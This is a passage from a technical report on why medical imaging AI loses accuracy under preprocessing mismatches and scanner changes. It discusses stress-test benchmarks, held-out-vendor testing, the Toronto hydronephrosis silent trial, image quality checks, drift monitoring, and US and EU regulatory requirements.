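| Grey noise (SD = 6 of 255 levels) | 0.79 | 77.3 | 88.1 | 68.1 |
| JPEG, strength 50 | 0.94 | 86.9 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| JPEG, strength 90 | 0.81 | 76.6 | 91.2 | 64.1 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 1 | 0.93 | 88.8 | 83.1 | 93.6 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 5 | 0.54 | 77.0 | 53.9 | 96.8 |

Blur and noise mainly caused false alarms, while CLAHE caused missed fractures. At the highest clip limit, the network missed 136 of 295 fractures, compared with 26 on the original images. CLAHE makes X-rays easier for people to read, and some viewing software applies it automatically, so a hospital could cause more missed fractures while trying to improve its images.

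The JPEG results show why a test needs to cover several strengths. Sensitivity fell to 81.7% at strength 50 but was back at 91.2% at strength 90, where specificity had collapsed. A developer who checked only sensitivity at the strongest setting would have found no problem. The paper's text gives an accuracy above 81% at strength 90, which is more favourable than its table. All the reported metrics depend on a threshold of 0.5, so it is unclear how much performance a new threshold could have recovered.

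A stress test is also much less useful if it repeats the changes used in training. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a later bone-age model with an average error of 5.6 months under "computational stressors". The researchers produced these stressors with the same augmentation program they used in training. The result shows that the model learned to handle those changes, but it is little evidence that the model can handle others. They also ran the test on the validation set, which developers normally use for tuning.

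### Benchmarks of corrupted images

Several research groups have built stress-test benchmarks following ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to everyday photographs. Some medical versions borrow most of their corruptions from photography. According to *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026), MediMeta-C has seven corruptions: motion blur, zoom blur, two kinds of noise, brightness, contrast and pixelation. None of these simulates a wrong CT window or a sharper reconstruction kernel.

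The stress test in *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 perturbations, 28 of them specific to medical imaging, such as metal streaks in CT and ghosting in MRI. The researchers tested two networks that outline structures, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, after adapting them in several ways. They measured performance by IoU, the overlap of two outlines divided by their combined area. IoU fell by an average of 0.025 in networks with all weights retrained and by an average of 0.048 in those adapted with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. A developer who chooses LoRA to save computing power should therefore repeat the stress test on the adapted model.

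Cui and colleagues also report that 9 of the 15 most harmful perturbations were specific to medical imaging, and conclude that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risk. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the outlining test included only 19 perturbations, so the worst 15 are most of them. With full retraining, the average losses in the paper's results table were also similar for general and medical perturbations, between about 0.02 and 0.03 for both networks.

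*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models that answer questions about images, using 18 kinds of degradation and 24,894 question–answer pairs. Three radiologists set two levels of degradation, a lower one that leaves the diagnostic features intact and a higher one that makes diagnosis difficult but still feasible. Average accuracy over both levels was only 3.0 percentage points lower than on clean images, although the researchers describe most models' weakness as severe. Accuracy fell more between the lower and the higher level than between clean images and the lower level. For commercial models, changes in intensity reduced accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and artefacts reduced it by 5.4.

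The researchers also asked each question ten times to measure how consistently a model answered. Models stayed about as consistent on degraded images even when their accuracy fell, so a hospital cannot rely on inconsistent answers as a warning that an image is unsuitable.

Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 36.1 points in *MedFM-Robust* but less than 3 in *MedQ-Deg*, even though both benchmarks draw questions from OmniMedVQA. They use different samples and corruptions, but the biggest difference is probably how they define severity. *MedFM-Robust* adjusts each perturbation until SSIM falls within a set range, 0.50 to 0.59 at the highest level, whether or not a radiologist could still read the image.

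The scaphoid results suggest that SSIM is a poor common scale for different kinds of image damage. The mildest level in *MedFM-Robust* covers an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98. On scaphoid images in that range, accuracy varied from 76% (blur with σ = 2) to 91% (faint colour noise). The scaphoid researchers report a strong linear relationship between SSIM and accuracy, but they left out the CLAHE images and averaged the rest into 25 groups that mixed different kinds of damage. A benchmark score can help a developer choose between two models, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose at a hospital.

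### Do artificial changes resemble real ones?

*Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) points out that real noise in medical images does not follow the bell curve used in most stress tests, and that its distribution depends on the type of scanner. A scanner upgrade can therefore change more than the amount of blur or random grain. In CT, the reconstruction kernel also spreads noise over neighbouring pixels, so it looks blotchy instead of grainy. A model could pass a test with simple noise and still fail on a low-dose scan.

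Few medical studies have directly compared artificial and real changes. *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation* (2018) did so for radiomic features, which are calculated measures of image properties such as texture. The researchers checked which features stayed stable when they rotated an image, shifted it or added noise, and which did when patients had a second scan. Some features passed the artificial test but failed the real one, and the number varied with the type of perturbation and the group of patients. Radiomic features are not neural networks, and a repeat scan does not involve a new manufacturer, but the result shows that passing an artificial test does not guarantee stability under real changes.

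Evidence from outside medicine is more favourable. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how well networks trained to outline objects in street scenes performed on artificially corrupted images and on real images taken in adverse conditions. The correlation was very strong, and it was stronger when using each network's result on its worst artificial corruption instead of its average across them. The paper concludes that researchers do not need to collect real images of such conditions.

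That conclusion goes too far for medical imaging. A correlation across networks means that networks that do well on artificial changes also tend to do well on real ones, but the losses can still differ in size. If every network lost 5 points under artificial changes and 10 under real ones, the correlation would be perfect. For the scaphoid screenshots, artificial shrinking predicted the MicroDicom results well but the ImageJ result badly.

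Artificial changes to images are best for finding weaknesses with little effort and for comparing candidate models. To estimate the actual loss in performance, developers need images with real differences, such as scans reconstructed with two kernels or exposures stored with and without processing.

### Leaving out one manufacturer

In a held-out-vendor test, the developer leaves one manufacturer's images out of training and then tests the model on them, so the test uses real differences between machines. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites a brain MRI study by Mårtensson and colleagues that found major losses in performance when scanners and protocols differed from those in the training data. The test can reveal such a loss before release if the developer's data includes images from several manufacturers.

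If the images come from four manufacturers' machines, the developer trains four networks, each without images from one manufacturer. A fifth network trains on images from all four, and every network uses the same number of images. The developer sets each network's threshold using images from manufacturers in its training data, then tests the network at that threshold on new patients scanned on the missing manufacturer's machines. The fifth network processes the same patients as a control. If it also performs poorly, the images are harder or the reference answers less reliable, as seemed partly true of the prostate MRI scans discussed earlier. Only the difference in performance between the two networks is due to unfamiliarity with the manufacturer. Because both networks process the same patients, the smaller sample sizes for paired comparisons apply.

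Dividing the images by patient also matters, because slices from one scan can otherwise end up in both the training and test sets. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, cites MRI work by Yagis and colleagues in which dividing the data by slice significantly inflated performance for this reason.

A developer can also hold out a software version, as with a manufacturer, by training the model without images from that version and then testing it on them. The DICOM header gives the version number. The newest version is the most realistic one to hold out, because a released model will meet versions newer than those in its training data. Even if the held-out images have no diagnoses, a jump in the share of patients flagged would be a warning.

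To pass, a model should stay within the limits for sensitivity and specificity on each manufacturer left out of training. An average can hide one unacceptable result behind two acceptable ones, as with the Philips machine in the Swiss screening programme. Internal scores can't replace this test. In the vertebral staging study, one of the pipelines with the best internal scores came last on the fourth manufacturer's images.

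Like most external validation, the test doesn't measure preprocessing mismatch. If each hospital in the collection uses a single manufacturer, the test cannot separate the machine's effect on performance from the effect of differences between patients. It also evaluates the training method rather than the finished product, because the released network has usually trained on images from every available manufacturer. A silent trial can test the finished product on a hospital's own images.

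### What others need to repeat the tests

Reporting checklists cover much of the necessary information. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (updated in 2024), has items on preprocessing and on robustness or sensitivity analysis. Kline and colleagues wrote a separate checklist that reviewers can use to score papers from 0 to 2 on each item, and a 0 is generally grounds for major revision or rejection. This checklist covers whether the preprocessing is clearly defined and justified, the range of scanners and settings, the versions of the core software, and sensitivity analyses.

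Even a paper that follows this advice may not be enough for others to rebuild the pipeline. Kline and colleagues' sample wording for CT gives the window, the conversion to 8 bits, the ImageNet constants, padding to a square and resizing to 224 × 224 pixels, but not the resizing routine or the padding value. If an engineer pads with zeros before standardising, the border is black, like air. If the engineer follows the order of the text and pads with zeros afterwards, the border takes the ImageNet mean, which in the red channel corresponds to about 48 HU, close to the value of brain tissue.

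A report that others can repeat would include:

- every step in order, with the library, version, interpolation rule, padding value and rounding
- the header fields that the software uses, and what it does if one is missing
- the number of images excluded, including those on which preprocessing failed
- the manufacturers and software versions in the training and test data
- the strength of each artificial change in physical units, with results at the release threshold
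- a few shareable reference files with the array after each step and the final score

The reference files are more useful than a longer description because anyone can run a parity test against them. Santomartino and colleagues shared the code and transformed images from their bone-age study, so others can apply the same stress test to a new model. But the version of the model they evaluated is no longer publicly available, so others can't check the original result or whether a later version fixed the problem.

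## Checks at the hospital and what the rules require

A hospital that buys an AI product rarely receives the developer's reference files or preprocessing swap results, so it has to judge the product from published evidence and then test it on its own images.

### The evidence a buyer can find

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched PubMed and a register of products cleared for sale in Europe in November 2024 for studies that tested commercial radiology products on patients. They found 545 studies of 252 products. Of these products, 135 (54%) had only one study and nine had ten or more. The most studied, Lunit Insight CXR, had 34. These figures leave out products with no studies, so the typical product on the market probably has even less evidence. In 269 of the studies, at least one author had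 a direct relationship with the manufacturer, such as a job, shares or payments. A single researcher designed and carried out the review, which may have affected which studies it includes.

The review looked at results by sex, age and ethnicity, not by scanner. But its formula for the worst result that an average can hide also works for scanners:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

A subgroup's sensitivity could be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/x, or zero if that is negative, where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the diseased patients. Suppose a study reports a sensitivity of 90%, and 20% of its cancers were imaged on the type of machine the hospital owns. If all the missed cancers were imaged on that type, its sensitivity would be 1 − 0.10/0.20 = 50%. At a share of 10%, it could be zero. Such extremes are unlikely, but a buyer can't rule them out without results for each type of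 machine.

Regulators' public documents sometimes contain such results. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined products approved in Japan. For 16 of the 20 products with a test of the software alone, the documents gave the number of cases but no information on age, sex or ethnicity. For one lung nodule detector, they included results by scanner maker. Its sensitivity was between 65% and 69% for all four makers, but it produced 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens scans and 1.3 on Canon scans. A hospital with Siemens scanners could therefore expect more than twice as many false alarms as one with Canon scanners, assuming similar patients.

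Prospective tests, which follow new patients as they arrive, are rare. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, only 33 of 717 US-authorised radiology devices with available documentation had been tested this way.

### A test on the hospital's own archive

The cheapest local check is a retrospective test. The hospital runs the product on every eligible examination from a fixed past period, including blurred images and those the software rejects. Choosing only good examples would repeat the curation that inflates benchmark scores. The hospital compares the output with the known diagnoses, separately for each machine and each version of the scanner software.

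Dividing the results this way quickly leaves few diseased patients in each group. Walston and colleagues calculate that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 diseased patients per subgroup. Their subgroups were men and women in tuberculosis studies, and 14 of the 21 data sets they examined were probably too small. The same calculation applies to scanners. If 10% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 1,400 examinations from each machine. In breast screening, with 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it needs more than 17,000.

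Few hospitals have that many from a recently upgraded machine. If the model finds 18 of 20 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 70% to 97%, which rules out a collapse but not a serious loss. Specificity is much easier to measure. With 500 healthy patients and a specificity of 90%, the margin of error is less than 3 percentage points. The hospital would therefore notice a jump in false alarms like the one in Grampian long before it knew how many cancers the model was missing.

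### Setting a local threshold

If the model ranks patients well but flags too many or too few, the hospital can choose a new decision threshold. It should set the threshold on one group of patients and measure the result on another, because a threshold tends to look better on the patients used to choose it. Machines whose images receive very different scores may need separate thresholds. If a machine has too few diagnoses to set its own threshold, score alignment can provide a provisional one.

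The hospital needs access to the scores to do this, and it should ask the developer whether the product's approved use covers the new setting.

### A silent trial in Toronto

A silent trial tests the product on files that arrive by the same route as in daily use, whereas a retrospective test uses archived files, which may have taken a different route.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* how such a trial exposed a failure at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model analyses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The condition often resolves by itself, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model was meant to identify these children early and spare others invasive tests.

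The researchers trained the model on images from 294 patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the data. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients while doctors treated the children as usual. Its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the preset threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

They suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, 42% compared with 36%. (The paper calls the new group predominantly right-sided, but most of the obstructed kidneys were still on the left.) The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalisation.

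To test the first two explanations, the researchers gave the network each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs. They then set all the ages or all the sides to zero to see how much each mattered. None of this helped much. Finally, they compared the files and found that the training images had been JPEGs, but the trial images were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. They saved the preprocessed trial images as JPEGs and reloaded them before giving them to the model.

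| Test images | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of original data | Images only | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | Images only | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Ages set to zero | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| First silent trial | Sides set to zero | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| First silent trial, saved as JPEG | Images only | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
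| First silent trial, saved as JPEG | Age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, saved as JPEG | Retrained, images only | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Second silent trial, saved as JPEG | Retrained, age and side added | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

For the image-only results, the total gap in AUC was 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, which can be split as in the first section of this report. With the training format restored, the AUC on the new patients was 0.84, so the site effect was 0.06 and the mismatch effect was 0.34. This assumes that the researchers used the same weights both times, as their table suggests. The groups also differed in the children's ages and the side of the kidney, but these differences could account for only a small part of the failure.

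Kwong and colleagues do not explain why the file format mattered so much. JPEG compression is an unlikely cause, since it usually changes pixel values only slightly. The cause may be the range of the values, because some Python libraries load a PNG as decimals between 0 and 1 but a JPEG as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A network trained on the larger numbers would then receive PNGs as almost black images, and saving them as JPEGs would restore the range. This would also explain why the confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that nearly all kidneys received the same score. The paper gives no pixel values, so readers can't check this explanation. A parity test on a few files would probably have found the fault before the trial began.

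Restoring the format fixed the model's ranking of kidneys but not its threshold. The researchers had set the threshold for 90% sensitivity, but in the first silent trial it gave 98% to 99%, with many false alarms. If the scores for obstructed and unobstructed kidneys each follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.85 allows a specificity of about 57% at 90% sensitivity, compared with the 32% they measured. At that sensitivity, the model would have wrongly flagged about 165 of the 387 unobstructed kidneys instead of 263, but missed about 14 of the 136 obstructed ones instead of 3.

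For the second silent trial, the researchers retrained the model on both the original data and the first trial's data, which may be why specificity rose. Age and side still made no real difference. The internal AUC of 0.90 may also have been slightly too high, because many children had several ultrasounds and the researchers describe the test set as a random sample, not one split by patient.

A silent trial can reveal some failures long before the outcomes are known. On the original data, the model would have flagged about 38% of kidneys. In the silent trial it flagged every kidney, so anyone tracking the share flagged would have known within days that something was wrong. Measuring sensitivity took longer because the researchers had to wait to learn which children had surgery.

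### Checking each image as it arrives

Software can check images before they reach the model. The simplest checks compare the header with a list of accepted machines, software versions, views and voxel sizes. But headers are unreliable. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found that one header field, the series description, included the X-ray view in only 56.5% of files. In 2.9% of those, relying on it would have meant labelling a side view as a frontal one.

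Their free program, AutoQC, therefore examines the pixels too. The researchers developed and tested it on 21,862 chest X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. It applies the conversion tables stored with the image, which reduced contrast differences between manufacturers. It removes text and markers, crops empty borders and corrects rotation. It also identifies the view, flags unusual proportions and scores image quality.

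On X-rays from outside the development data, the quality check flagged 34.0% of the poor images and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the good ones. It mostly missed scratches and dead pixels. When the researchers left out images with these faults, it caught all the remaining poor ones, including those that were blurred, too sharp or low in contrast. The check's usefulness depends on how common poor images are. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays are poor, it would flag 17 of them and about 31 good ones, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

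AutoQC changes the images, so it can also create a preprocessing mismatch. Selby and colleagues used X-rays with their text intact to train a network to recognise frontal views, and its accuracy fell significantly when they removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on X-rays without text did well on test images with or without it. A hospital that runs such a program before a finished product should therefore use it only to flag images, unless the developer trained the product on images altered the same way. The researchers built AutoQC to clean research collections. It took about 17 seconds per image with 100 processors and a graphics card, and a hospital would have to test separately whether it works on a live connection.

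### Why rejected images count as a cost

A check that rejects difficult images improves the model's accuracy on the rest, but someone still has to diagnose the patients whose images were rejected. In Thailand, for example, clinic nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and Google's screening system checked the photographs for damage to the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in its first six months. Some clinics could not darken the room properly, which made the photographs worse. Nurses had to retake photographs or refer patients to a specialist, sometimes at another hospital, even when they saw nothing wrong in the image.

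Suppose a system rejects the images of 21% of patients, whether or not they have the disease, and has a sensitivity of 90% on the rest. It finds 0.79 × 90% = 71% of the diseased patients. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected image, it misses fewer diseased patients, but it sends 210 of every 1,000 people to a specialist in addition to those the model flags. A hospital should therefore report the rejection rate with the sensitivity and count what happened to the patients whose images were rejected. It should also compare rejection rates between machines, since a scanner upgrade could raise the rate on one of them.

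### Monitoring when the diagnoses are missing

After the trial, the hospital needs to notice changes, often before it has any diagnoses. It can monitor the headers, the pixels or the model's scores, each of which reveals different problems.

A header monitor detects a new software version on the first day but doesn't show whether it matters. A pixel monitor compares new images with older ones by brightness, sharpness or a network's numerical description of them. It can detect changes the header does not record, but harmless changes and different patients also trigger it.

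In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested three methods for detecting changes in chest X-ray data, using the arrival of COVID-19 and artificial changes. How well the methods worked depended heavily on the number of images and the patients. The researchers also found that monitoring a model's performance alone is a poor way to detect changes in its input.

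A score monitor tracks the share of patients the model flags. In the bell-curve example from the section on thresholds, the model flags 5.5% of women. If a programme examines 1,000 women a week and investigates whenever the share is more than three standard errors from normal, the limits are about 3.3% and 7.7%. Raising every score by 0.5 increases the share to about 13%, so the programme would detect the change in the first week.

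But if the change affects just one of ten equally busy machines, the overall share rises only to 6.3%, and the monitor raises no alarm. A separate monitor for that machine has an upper limit of about 12%, because the share varies more when it is based on only 100 examinations a week. It would raise an alarm in more than half of the weeks, so the hospital would probably notice within two weeks.

Some failures barely change the flagged share, even without score alignment. In the earlier example of blurred images, sensitivity falls from 64% to 26% at a fixed threshold, but the flagged share drops only from 5.5% to 5.2% because so few of the women have cancer. A pixel monitor might detect the blur, but it could not show how many cancers the model was missing. To measure that, the hospital still needs diagnoses, which it can collect continuously from biopsies and follow-up, or it can have radiologists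 read a random sample of examinations without seeing the model's output. The sample has to include examinations the model did not flag, because those contain the missed cancers.

### Change control for scanner upgrades

An alarm after the upgrade is a poor substitute for a test before it. Change control means that nobody changes part of the imaging chain until someone has checked the effect on the products that depend on it. For a scanner upgrade, the hospital could proceed as follows:

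1. The imaging department tells the people responsible for the AI product which machine will change, when, and which settings the new software affects.
2. Before the upgrade, the hospital saves the model's scores for several hundred recent examinations. If possible, it also saves the FOR PROCESSING images.
3. If the manufacturer can process those exposures again with the new software, the hospital runs the unchanged model on both versions.
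4. The hospital upgrades one machine first and runs the model silently on its new images, while the other machines serve as a comparison.
5. A named person decides whether to keep the threshold, change it or switch the product off for that machine, and records the decision.

Step 3 gives the clearest answer because the patients are the same. It also needs little storage, since unprocessed mammograms from 250 examinations take up about 28 gigabytes. Step 4 is based on what happened by accident in Grampian, where staggered upgrades helped researchers trace the rise in recalls to the software.

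A hospital can use the same procedure when the AI product itself is updated. It can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of local images, so that a change in patients does not affect the comparison.

### What US rules ask about scanners

The US places binding conditions on each type of medical device. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (2020), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancer. It requires the developer to test the software on enough cases from important subgroups, including groups defined by how the images were acquired. The labelling must describe compatible imaging hardware and protocols, and situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also summarise results by relevant factors, such as imaging equipment.

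The rule for triage software, which moves urgent cases up a radiologist's list, comes closer to addressing preprocessing. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.892.2080*, the labelling must also describe "requirements for input images". A developer could use that description to state the accepted bit depth, compression and reconstruction kernel, although the rule does not mention them.

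Developers can also plan product changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes and how the developer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives non-binding advice, and Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the final version to 18 August 2025.

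A rule published on 17 June 2026 makes a predetermined change control plan part of the definition of one device type, software that uses machine learning to take measurements from images. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* requires the labelling to include a version history and explain how the developer will inform users of changes. The test data must also cover subgroups defined by image acquisition.

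These plans cover changes that the AI developer makes, which can include adding support for a new scanner. They do not stop a scanner manufacturer from changing its image processing while the AI product stays the same, as happened in Grampian.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in early October 2026. It covers a product's whole life, from design to use. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends separate results by clinical site and by the equipment that acquired the data, and monitoring after sale. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's concerns about bias include models trained too closely on images from one scanner or site. The FDA's list for fiscal 2026 gave the final version only second priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical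 robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

In its comments on the draft, the American College of Radiology (ACR) asked the FDA to also consider AI-based image reconstruction, because it may affect image quality and diagnosis. This software is part of scanner processing, so an update to one AI product could change the input to another.

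### What EU rules ask, and from when

In the EU, an AI product for diagnosis normally has to satisfy two laws. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, requires a device used with other equipment to be safe and perform as specified in that combination. The manufacturer must state any restrictions on such combinations and the minimum hardware and network requirements for its software. It must also collect data on the device's performance after sale. Significant changes to a certified device generally need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before they go on sale.

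The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI for medical diagnosis. Developers must use data that suit the setting where the system will operate, and their instructions must describe known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. This rule resembles the American change control plans.

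The AI Act also places duties on hospitals, which must follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. To the extent that they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that crops, converts or compresses images before the product receives them seems to have such control. The Act does not set a technical standard for preprocessing, so the developer's instructions will largely determine what this duty means in practice.

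Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation still applies.

None of the provisions described here requires a scanner manufacturer to warn other companies that develop AI products before it changes its image processing. A hospital can partly close this gap in its contracts by requiring the scanner manufacturer to announce upgrades that affect stored images. It can also require the AI developer to state which software versions it has tested and to help set a new threshold if the AI's scores shift.
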